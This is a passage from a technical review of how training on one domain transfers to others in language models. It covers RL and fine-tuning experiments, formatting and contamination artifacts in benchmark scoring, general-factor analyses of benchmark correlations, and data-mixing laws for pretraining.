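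Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found more interference in *Can One Domain Help Others?*. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and its instruct version, which had already been trained on example answers to follow instructions. Three kinds of mathematics training lowered the average coding score in both models, by between 2 and 38 points. But scores did not fall on every test. After training on one collection of varied mathematics problems, the base model's HumanEval score rose from 70.1 to 82.0, while its score on MBPP, the test of basic Python exercises, fell from 64.8 to 39.2. The HumanEval result is almost the same as Cheng and colleagues' 82.3, so the results of the two experiments are closer than their conclusions suggest.

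Part of the interference may come from the form of the answers. Li and colleagues tested models with templates (the fixed wording around each question) other than the one used in training. An instruct model trained on logic problems scored 73.2 on MATH500 with its training template and 1.8 with another, so the low score plainly didn't mean it had forgotten its mathematics. When the base model got worse at mathematics after training on code, the researchers also found that badly formatted answers made the results harder to extract.

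Combining subjects had effects that one would not expect from the separate runs. Training on mathematics alone lowered the base model's coding average by 3.2 points and training on puzzles alone raised it by 3.9, but training on both lowered it by 22.6. Adding code to the mixture prevented this decline and gave the best overall average, although the puzzle score was lower than with training on puzzles alone.

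Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results in *Reasoning Gym*, a collection of more than 100 programs that generate and check problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model on one category of problem at a time. Training on algorithms raised its algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2. Scores improved in 13 of the 16 combinations of training and test category they reported.

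Low starting scores left plenty of room for these gains, and the reward included a bonus for correct formatting. On established tests, the benefit of training on generated mathematics problems depended on the model. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size gained 1.1, little more than sampling error. Both gained only half a point on GSM8K, where they had started above 76.

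Instruction tuning seems to provide some of the same benefit as training on another subject. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on logic problems raised the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4, almost exactly the instruct model's starting score. The same training raised the instruct model's score by only 4.2 points.

### Bringing out what pretraining stored

Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model learns a lot of mathematics in pretraining but doesn't use it reliably. Reinforcement learning on any subject might then bring out this knowledge by encouraging habits such as working step by step. Researchers call this elicitation. Logic puzzles would be different because pretraining data contains few of them, so the model would have to learn the skill during reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the pattern of transfer well, but neither team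 measured how much of each subject the pretraining data contained.

If the model already has the knowledge, the rewards should not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with deliberately poor rewards. Its MATH-500 score started at 49.4 per cent and rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards. It rose by 24.1 points when only certain wrong answers earned a reward, by 21.4 when rewards were random, and by 13.8 when any boxed answer earned one.

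Training with poor rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Much of the research on transfer uses Qwen models, so training on other subjects may seem to improve mathematics more than it would in another model family.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code, without running it, as it solves a problem. Before training, 65 per cent of the answers included code, and these were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training raised the share with code to over 90 per cent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a share of 90 per cent would have given a score of 57.6, a gain of only 8 points. Using code more often therefore can't account for the whole improvement by itself.

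Random rewards favour no particular answer, but they can still change a model. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can change the probability of a token before the model writes new solutions. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which it can't reach because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts decreases but not increases for such tokens, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already does most.

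*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes two rival explanations and calls the question open. The first is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a new benchmark. The second explanation is that strong models improve for reasons unrelated to clipping, whose effect may be too small to matter. Shao and colleagues also found a clear advantage for correct rewards on the 2025 AIME competition, which was written after the models' training data ended. The poor rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

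*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides some evidence that training elicits existing abilities in models outside the Qwen family. The researchers gave an OLMo 2 model strings of random tokens and random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt alone may elicit useful behaviour that training then reinforces. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that, across several model families, reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model judging the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Improving open-ended writing, however, required a judging model and worked better with open-ended requests.

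Elicitation explains the results on logic less well. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73 per cent. Training that makes the first attempt succeed more often may therefore only be making an existing ability more reliable. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as we would expect if training had only elicited existing abilities. But on Zebra puzzles, which require combining many clues, training extended the range of problems that both sizes of model could solve. The larger trained model also stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every number of attempts tested. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can do more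 than elicit existing abilities, although the curves change with the sampling settings and so can't firmly separate old abilities from new ones.

### Better answers or better formatting

A simpler objection is that many models could already solve the problems, and training only taught them to write their answers in the format the scoring program reads. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven prominent papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported much lower scores before training than official or standardised evaluations of the same models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly.

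In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect outside mathematics. He compared four 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics with their base models on MMLU, a harder version of MMLU, and ARC-Challenge. On a question about average speed, one base model gave its final answer as "B) 5 m/s", while the version trained on mathematics put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that looks only for boxed answers marks only the second correct.

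With scoring programs from public code, training appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 points. With one program that read answers in either form, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82 per cent of the apparent gain came from formatting. The figure was 77 per cent based on language models' readings of a sample of the answers. It was lower with some other choices, including 56 per cent with a public program that also looks for letters outside the box and 31 per cent for one model and test with a different prompt.

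The result did not hold for a larger model. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with another method, Lyu attributes 2.1 per cent of the gain to formatting (95 per cent interval −18.5 to 19.9). The base model already put nearly all its answers in a box when asked, so training had little formatting left to teach. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the difference may be due to the training method rather than size. But Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern of transfer at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion, which would be surprising if formatting were the main cause.

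Formatting is therefore a serious problem for any claim that a small base model improved by 20 points in a new subject, since the model may only have learned to present its answers properly. But formatting doesn't explain well why gains differ between subjects, because better formatting should help with logic as much as with mathematics.

### Transfer from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers also has uneven effects on other tasks. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) used four multiple-choice benchmarks, each in the same 11 languages. They fine-tuned nine instruct models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on one benchmark in one language at a time, using at most 300 examples, then tested them on every other combination of benchmark and language. To save compute, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the originals fixed.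 The table shows the average change in percentage points over three seeds.

| Tested on | Average change | Share that improved | Share that fell by 1 point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, another language | +1.25 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Another task, same language | +0.81 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Another task and language | +0.78 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

Transfer was strongest between languages on the same task, where it provided about 62 per cent of the gain from training on the target itself. Between tasks, it often worked in one direction only. A broad knowledge test based on MMLU improved after training on any of the other three benchmarks but did almost nothing for them in return. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, helped the others most and was itself the easiest to damage. It may have been more helpful partly because models learned to predict its whole text,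 while for the other benchmarks they learned to predict only the answer. (Narrow fine-tuning can also spread unwanted behaviour, which accuracy on such tests would not reveal.)

Languages also differed in how much they helped and gained from each other, as they did in pretraining. Spanish gained the most from training in other languages, and Hindi and Bengali gained the least. Training in English helped Bengali more than training in Hindi did, although Hindi is more closely related to Bengali.

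When models trained on a task in one language were tested on the same task in another, the test language accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in results, the training language for 9 per cent and the model for 4 per cent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, mathematics improved whatever the model trained on. For a developer judging whether new data will help a task, the task's past response to training may therefore be a better guide than its apparent similarity to the data.

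Detailed predictions were much less reliable. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could separate strong recipients from weak ones, but the exact order differed across the nine models. The results also depended on the fine-tuning method. When they updated all the parameters in some of the models instead, the changes correlated with the original ones (Pearson correlation 0.83), but only about 67 per cent went in the same direction.

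### Predicting transfer before training

In *DataProphet*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) report much better predictions for models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples from each of 14 datasets, two for each of seven kinds of task, and tested it on all 14. Training sometimes helped a different kind of task more than a similar one. Training on questions about text in images improved results on another dataset of that kind by 17.9 per cent and on a geometry dataset by 21.7 per cent. Training on questions about phone screens improved results on a chart test by 5.6 per cent and on a spatial reasoning test by 12.9 per cent.

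These figures are percentages of the score before training, which may make the result look more surprising than it is. A rise of 5 points is a 6 per cent gain on a starting score of 80, but a 14 per cent gain on a starting score of 35. In the researchers' later experiments, models scored around 84 on the chart test and 40 on the spatial one. If the starting scores differed as much, the two gains might be about equal in points.

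To predict how much a source dataset s will help a target t, the researchers calculate

M(s→t) = Q × A × I × P(s) × V(s) / P(t).

Q, A and I are the average similarities between the two datasets' questions, answers and images. P is the perplexity of a dataset's answers for the untrained model, so it is higher for harder data. V measures the variety of the questions. The similarities are the same in both directions, so the formula predicts unequal transfer only when the datasets differ in difficulty or variety. If two datasets are equally varied, the harder one should help the easier one more than the easier one helps the harder one.

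The formula's ranking of the datasets had a Kendall correlation of 0.86 with the measured results, so it put about 93 per cent of pairs in the right order. Removing perplexity from the formula lowered the correlation to 0.49, and removing image similarity lowered it to 0.63. The similarity of questions and answers mattered less. Similarity therefore helps to predict transfer, but an intuitive label such as "chart task" captures it poorly.

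Qi and colleagues also used the predictions to set the shares of the 14 datasets in a mixture of 280,000 examples. The average score was 71.0, compared with 67.6 for equal shares and 70.8 for shares based on the measured gains. In a smaller experiment with reinforcement learning, using the predictions raised the average score from 58.3 to 59.5.

This success doesn't show that transfer is predictable in general. The researchers chose the parts of the formula by testing them on the same 14 datasets and one model, and the rankings include each dataset's effect on its own test, which is easy to predict. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used nine models and far fewer training examples, so their effects were smaller and harder to rank. They found that the order changes from model to model, which suggests that a developer would at least need to recalculate the scores for each model. *Transferability for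 General Reasoning* (2026) goes further and proposes estimating transfer from the gradients during reinforcement learning, so that the choice of the next subject can adapt as the model changes.

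## Why scores on different benchmarks still rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even on quite different subjects. This seems to conflict with the evidence that data for one task often does little for another. If mathematics data barely helps with programming, it is not obvious why the best models at mathematics should also be among the best at programming.

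Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The notes to the analysis swap the last two figures and mention 15 benchmarks, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as its rank on another benchmark in the same category.

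Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ability. One benchmark in the set covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

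### How large is the general factor?

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for much of the variation, researchers often call it a general factor. Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

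In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance in benchmark scores. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. It was high for models that did well at operating computers and office tasks, and low for models that did well at understanding video and very difficult mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and the analysis estimated these from similar models, so the exact shares of variance are uncertain.

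Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a much larger general factor, which accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. Part of this is progress over time, as the share was 77 per cent after he removed the average improvement with release date. In four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 per cent for models from the year to March 2024 to 80 per cent for those from the next six months and 64 per cent for later ones. He interprets the fall as growing specialisation, but the last group contained only four models.

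Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that, once he removed the general factor, the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. But arithmetic alone would produce about this average. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it leaves five remainders that add up to almost zero for every model. If one is positive, the others must be negative on balance, so the average correlation has to be about −1/4. The differences between the correlations are more informative. Graduate-level science still had a correlation of +0.59 with competition mathematics, but −0.80 with school mathematics. That could reflect real differences in what developers emphasised, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

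The largest dataset comes from *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. The paper compared six theories of how abilities might be organised and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size. Size was associated with about 40 per cent of the variation in scores, but that figure includes effects of size that differ between benchmarks, so it is not the general factor's share. Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited by Krakauer, attributed 66 per cent of the variance across 591 models to a general factor.

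The separate factors behaved very differently from the general one. The factor for IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, showed no clear increase with model size but was much higher in models set up to use a chat format. Those models tended to be lower on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning through long stories, though this result was less stable. Hardy and colleagues caution that their results are associations, and that this kind of analysis is known to exaggerate the general factor in human test scores.

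The shares range from about half to 90 per cent partly because they depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. They also depend on how the scores are scaled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. One factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks had in common. After the scores were rescaled to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100 per cent, there were three main factors, which explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Kearns regards the single dominant factor as a stand-in for model size. But the rescaled analysis gave almost the same split whether or not it included size, so the rescaling probably caused the split.

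### High correlations with opposite data needs

Even a very large general factor is compatible with tasks that need completely different data. Suppose that a model's scores on two benchmarks, measured from the average, are

A = s + t and B = s − t,

where s is the overall scale of the model, meaning the compute and data that went into it, and t is the emphasis of its training data. A positive t favours A and a negative t favours B. Across models, s has a standard deviation of 3, t has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated.

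Each score then has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, and the covariance between them is 9 − 1 = 8. The correlation is therefore 8/10, or 0.8, and the first principal component explains 90 per cent of the variance. Yet among models of the same scale, a model that scores one point higher on A scores one point lower on B, so the correlation is −1. Similarly, richer households spend more on both housing and travel, but among households with the same income, those that spend more on one have less left for the other.

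The correlation depends on how much the models differ in scale. If the standard deviation of s is 2 instead of 3, the correlation falls to 0.6 and the first component's share falls to 80 per cent. If it is 1, the correlation is zero and the share is 50 per cent. The decline that Krakauer observed could therefore have happened just because the later models were closer to one another in overall ability, with no change in how much developers specialised.

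Real benchmarks are rarely so opposed. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average rank correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. Models with the same number of parameters can still differ greatly in how long they trained, so this control removes only part of the effect of scale. The pretraining experiments that selected data for one benchmark at a time held both model size and the number of tokens constant, and scores on only some pairs of benchmarks still rose and fell together.

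### Three explanations and what they predict

The general factor could arise in at least three ways, which make different predictions about a skill that no developer has trained for.

One possible explanation is real generalisation, in which learning one skill improves many others because they depend on the same abilities. Epoch AI calls a world where this fully explains the pattern "deep". In that world, any training that makes a model better at the tested skills should also make it better at a new one, even if the model is no larger.

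Scores could also rise together without such broad transfer, because models are trained with more compute and data. Larger models trained on more text learn more of the skills it contains, including those that all domains share and more of the rare ones. They should therefore do better at the new skill if ordinary text contains enough of what it requires, even though extra training on programming or mathematics might not help.

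Scores may also rise together because developers train for every tested skill at once. A company with more money can buy mathematics problems, programming exercises and simulated office work, and its model will improve at all three even if none of them helps the others. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world. In that world, a new skill should lag behind until somebody collects data for it.

Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in the deep and contingent worlds. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The second component is weak, so the evidence does seem slight. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders seldom know what a model has seen in training.

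### Giving every model the same preparation

A more practical approach is to prepare all the models equally. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models in total. They used Kendall's correlation to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. A correlation of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 76 per cent of pairs of models in the same order, and 0.76 means 88 per cent.

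| Measure | Models as released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement of a factual-recall test with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between text prediction and benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| First component's share of variance | 70% | 86% |
| The same share for Qwen models alone | 74% | 93% |

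Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The general factor became stronger after equal preparation, which should have weakened it if it came mainly from developers preparing for all the tests at once. In the worked example, fine-tuning every model on the same questions removes much of the variation in t and leaves s. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that the smaller components in ordinary scores may reflect how much each model had trained on particular kinds of task.

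The shared variation in scores that remained after fine-tuning seems to come largely from scale, since the first component rose with pretraining compute. For models without instruction training, loss on recent text before any fine-tuning also predicted their benchmark ranking afterwards, with an average coefficient of 0.78. For instruction-trained models, the average was only 0.51. The text was from 2025, after the models' release, so they could not have memorised it.

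These results favour shared growth as the main source of the general factor, at least in small open models, but they don't rule out real generalisation. Every model was trained on every task before the test, so the experiment shows how well models can learn a task but provides little evidence about how well they do without that training. The models also varied in size by a factor of 200, and even the Qwen models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. High agreement is expected when models differ this much in size. A stricter test would compare models of equal size trained on different data.

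Preparation for benchmarks seems to explain some of the apparent progress between generations of models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may look better than another only because it trained more on the tested task. Practice on similar questions is enough to cause this, even if no test questions leaked. According to a summary of their results from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, older and newer models followed the same relation between scale and MMLU scores after equal fine-tuning. Developers have good reason to prepare their models this way. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves, in a mathematical model of competition between developers, that current benchmarks allow no stable outcome because some developer can always gain by changing its training. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test gives a single stable outcome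 that ranks models by their underlying quality.

The preparation that models lack may often be fairly superficial. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave models one example from a benchmark and then trained them with reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, with no separate training set. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, both tests of math word problems, became much more consistent. One example can teach a model the expected form of an answer but can hardly teach it a new branch of mathematics, although the reinforcement learning may have taught it more.

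The closest evidence about skills that nobody trained on comes from the controlled experiments described earlier, which compared models of the same size. Reinforcement learning on other subjects improved logic scores far less than training on logic did. Selecting web pages to improve scores on ten benchmarks helped with 39 others in only one of two pools of text. Generalisation therefore occurs, but too unevenly to explain the whole general factor. High scores on existing benchmarks are good evidence that a model would learn a new task well, but weaker evidence that it can already do the task.

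## Forecasting what a data mixture will produce

Scale accounts for much of the difference between models' benchmark scores, but a developer with a fixed budget can still choose the data. A large training run is too expensive to repeat with dozens of mixtures, so developers usually experiment with small proxy models and extrapolate. In the simplest version, *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains many small models on different mixtures, uses regression to predict the results of untried mixtures, and trains the large model on the mixture with the best prediction. Other researchers fit a data mixing law, a formula that gives the loss on each domain for any set of mixing weights.

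### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with small models trained on five mixtures of GitHub code and web pages. After they subtracted a constant, the logarithm of the loss on each domain fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. For any number of domains, their law is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁h₁ + tᵢ₂h₂ + …),

where Lᵢ is the loss on domain i and hⱼ is the mixing weight of domain j. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture would remove, and kᵢ sets the size of the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how training on domain j affects domain i, and is negative if it helps. The researchers avoided the more usual power law because it would give an infinite loss for a domain with no share at all, whereas a model that has never trained on books can still predict them fairly well.

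Suppose the loss on code is 1 + 2 exp(−3h) and the loss on web text is 2 + exp(−2(1 − h)), where h is the share of code. The average of the two losses is lowest when h is about 0.62. If the developer cares twice as much about web text as about code, the best share of code falls to about 0.48. If only code matters, the best share is 1. The best mixture therefore depends on how much the developer cares about each task, even when the data and model stay the same.

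Ye and colleagues tested the law on 32 mixtures of code, web pages and books. They fitted it to 24 of the mixtures and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.008 for web pages and 0.007 for books. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses gave errors of 0.876, 0.105 and 0.133. When they fitted the law to five broad domains of the Pile, they found that most domains had little effect on one another. Training on dialogue helped with internet text, while training on code and generated mathematics hindered prose.

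This law holds for one model size and one length of training, so Ye and colleagues combined it with ordinary scaling laws for model size and training length. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, with 30 billion tokens per model, and extrapolated each loss curve to 100 billion tokens. They then used the trend across sizes to predict each mixture's loss for a model with one billion parameters. Finally, they fitted the exponential law to these 20 predictions and chose the mixture weights with the lowest predicted loss.

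The resulting model needed 73 per cent of the training steps to match one trained on the default mixture. The researchers estimated that a model trained on the default mixture would need 48 per cent more steps to match the new model's final performance. The predicted losses were somewhat too low, which they attribute to the laws for model size and training length, but the predictions ranked the mixtures correctly.

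### The additive law and its test at 7 billion parameters

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mixture, the model size and the amount of data into one formula:

L = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss on the target, and E is the part that neither a better mixture nor larger scale would remove. The next term is the loss that depends on the mixture. Cᵢ describes how useful domain i is for the target, and γᵢ describes how quickly its benefit levels off as its share grows. The last two terms are the usual ones for N parameters and D tokens.

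The law has to be fitted separately for each target. Suppose there are two domains, code and web text, both with γ equal to one half. For a target where C is 2 for code and 1 for web text, the best mixture is 80 per cent code. For a target with those values reversed, it is 20 per cent code. Model size does not change these mixtures, because N and D appear in separate terms from the mixture weights.

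The researchers fitted the law to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven domains, and used it to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on new mixtures. The average error was 0.31 per cent for C4 (a collection of web pages), 0.80 per cent for books, 1.17 per cent for code and 4.45 per cent for Wikipedia. The mean over all seven domains was about 1.4 per cent.

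They also trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. One used the mixture weights with the lowest predicted average loss on the seven domains. Another used those with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality post-training dataset that was not part of the mixture. Each of these two models had the lowest loss of the four on its own target. The table gives their benchmark scores. CORE is the median over a standard collection of tasks, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

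| Mixing weights | CORE | MMLU | BoolQ | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the seven domains | 56 | 32 | 60 | 72 | 65 |
| Best for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 | 72 | 65 |
| Equal weights | 53 | 30 | 46 | 70 | 65 |
| Natural proportions | 52 | 25 | 51 | 71 | 65 |

Choosing the weights clearly helped on MMLU and BoolQ and hardly mattered on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. On ARC-Challenge, the natural proportions did best, scoring 43 against 40 for the other three. These runs test only the choice of weights, because the researchers lowered the learning rate during training, as developers normally do, and so could not use the law to predict the losses.

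According to Shukor and colleagues' figures, the small language-model runs together used about four times as much compute as one of the 7-billion-parameter runs. They found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough to fit the law, fewer than they used at most sizes, so the small runs could use less compute. Even then, the method saves compute mainly when the final model is much larger or trains for much longer.

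### Do the best weights depend on model size?

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, points out that the additive law and RegMix both depend on the assumption that if one mixture beats another in a small model, it will also do so in a large one. Ye and colleagues found that this was only roughly true. When they ranked 20 mixtures at several model sizes, at most 10 kept the same order relative to one another at every size. Across different lengths of training, at most 11 did. The best share of web text to keep when filtering for benchmarks also seemed to grow with compute.

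The capacity-aware law of Li and colleagues allows the best weights to change. They treat each dataset as a blend of hidden domains, since an encyclopaedia may teach both facts and reasoning, and make the same assumption as Dai and Zheng about how training divides the model's capacity. Their approximate solution is

L = C + Σ Kᵢ / (wᵢ^αᵢ M^βᵢ),

where wᵢ is the share of hidden domain i in the whole mixture, M is the size of the model, and the other constants come from fitting. Because each hidden domain has its own exponent βᵢ, some parts of the loss shrink faster than others as the model grows. Suppose there are two hidden domains with α equal to 1, β is 0.4 for one and 0.2 for the other, and equal shares are best for a small model. For a model ten times as large, the best share of the domain with the lower β is about 56 per cent.

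According to Li and colleagues' fitted law, larger models should get more knowledge data and less mathematics and code. The derivation assumes that the shares of the hidden domains vary only slightly between mixtures, so the law may be unreliable for extreme mixtures, such as one with almost no code.

Dai and Zheng compared their own formula with the exponential law, the additive law, RegMix and one other method. For each method, they trained new models on the mixture it predicted would be best when all domains count equally. The mixture from their own formula gave the lowest perplexity in all four settings. This supports the idea of capacity competition, although Shukor and colleagues found that allowing for model size made little difference. When they let the mixture weights in their law interact with model size and the amount of data, the average prediction error for language models fell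 only from 1.39 to 1.30 per cent. For models that process images as well as text, the resulting mixtures were about as good as those from the simpler law.

### How often small models rank datasets correctly

A developer often needs to choose between whole datasets, such as two filtered versions of the web, and has no formula to describe how they differ. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well results from small models predict which dataset will be better for a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets with three random seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results in a small model also did so in the largest.

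Comparing models with 150 million parameters by their average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks identified the better dataset in about 80 per cent of pairs. This is useful because these models took only about 2 per cent of the compute of the largest ones. But guessing would be right half the time, and about 60 of the 300 pairs were still wrong. Many of these were probably close calls, since several of the datasets differ only in how strictly the same web pages were filtered.

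Prediction accuracy varied greatly by task. ARC-Easy was predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the largest models. HellaSwag needed much more compute, and scores on both HellaSwag and WinoGrande gave almost no information until the small runs reached a certain amount of compute. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. For BoolQ, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained copies of the largest models.

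Magnusson and colleagues explain part of this variation by comparing the gap between datasets' scores with how much a score changes between random seeds. Even in the largest models, the standard deviation across seeds on most tasks could be up to 2 points for some datasets. If two datasets' scores differ by one point, a single small run is unlikely to show which dataset is better.

None of the eight versions of scaling-law fitting the researchers tried was better than ranking the datasets at a single small model size with the same compute. Fitting a scaling law to several model sizes should in principle help, because it can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) also cites evidence that small models stop being a valid guide to data selection once other training settings change.

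### Are the fitted weights better than equal weights?

A more basic test is whether these methods beat giving every domain the same weight. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on six sets of domains, using models with 160 million parameters and measuring average perplexity over the domains. No method beat equal weights on all six sets. Trying ten mixtures beat equal weights on four sets, as did Ye and colleagues' exponential law. Of the methods that adjust the weights during training, Skill-It beat equal weights on five sets, DoReMi on three and DoGE on one.

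The exponential formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in loss when the researchers fitted it to complete training runs on many mixtures. In the comparison, however, each method could use at most ten extra runs, and fitting the formula to seven domains takes at least eight. The resulting mixture had a perplexity of 28.1, worse than the 26.4 for equal weights. When Chen and colleagues limited the experiments to half the compute of one full run, the trial runs had to be much shorter and the perplexity rose to 37.7. Their own method re-estimates the effect of each domain throughout the main run, and it beat equal weights on all six sets, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points.

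Equal weights are unusually hard to beat here because Chen and colleagues gave every domain the same importance. Equal weights would be ideal for that target if domains interacted only by competing for capacity. For other targets they may be a poor choice, as the BoolQ scores of the 7-billion-parameter models suggest. The set of domains changes during real development, and in an experiment with five such changes, *Olmix* (2026) reports a gain of 11.6 per cent on downstream tasks over training without any mixing method. After each change, the researchers kept part of the existing mixture, which used 74 per cent less compute than recalculating all of it, with no loss of performance.

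### From predicted loss to benchmark scores

Most mixing laws predict loss, but developers usually want to know how many problems the model will solve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that a given loss corresponds to a given level of ability across changes in model size, architecture and the way text is split into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Changing the mixture changes the pretraining data, so this evidence doesn't cover comparisons between mixtures. Two models trained on different mixtures can have the same average loss even though one is better at code and the other at history.

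*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, even when the data stays fixed, scores on a task follow no predictable scaling law more often than not. Scores on some tasks rose and then fell with scale, some showed no trend, and others improved suddenly. Changing the pretraining data, or even the text used to measure loss, could change the apparent law.

Li and colleagues reduce the problem by using many losses instead of one average. They predict the score on a benchmark as

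score = C + A / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + B)),

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses on more than 200 sets of text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the benchmark. The curve is S-shaped, so it can represent a test on which models stay near guessing for a while, improve quickly and then level off. It fitted 14 common benchmarks with low error.

They combined this formula with their capacity-aware law and fitted both to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then chose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for any token. With that mixture, the model's weighted average score on seven benchmarks was 53.2, compared with 52.6 using mixture weights from Shukor and colleagues' law, 51.9 using Ye and colleagues' law and 51.4 using mixture weights taken directly from a small model. The score was 49.6 with a mixture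 that people designed after testing many recipes on the large model itself.

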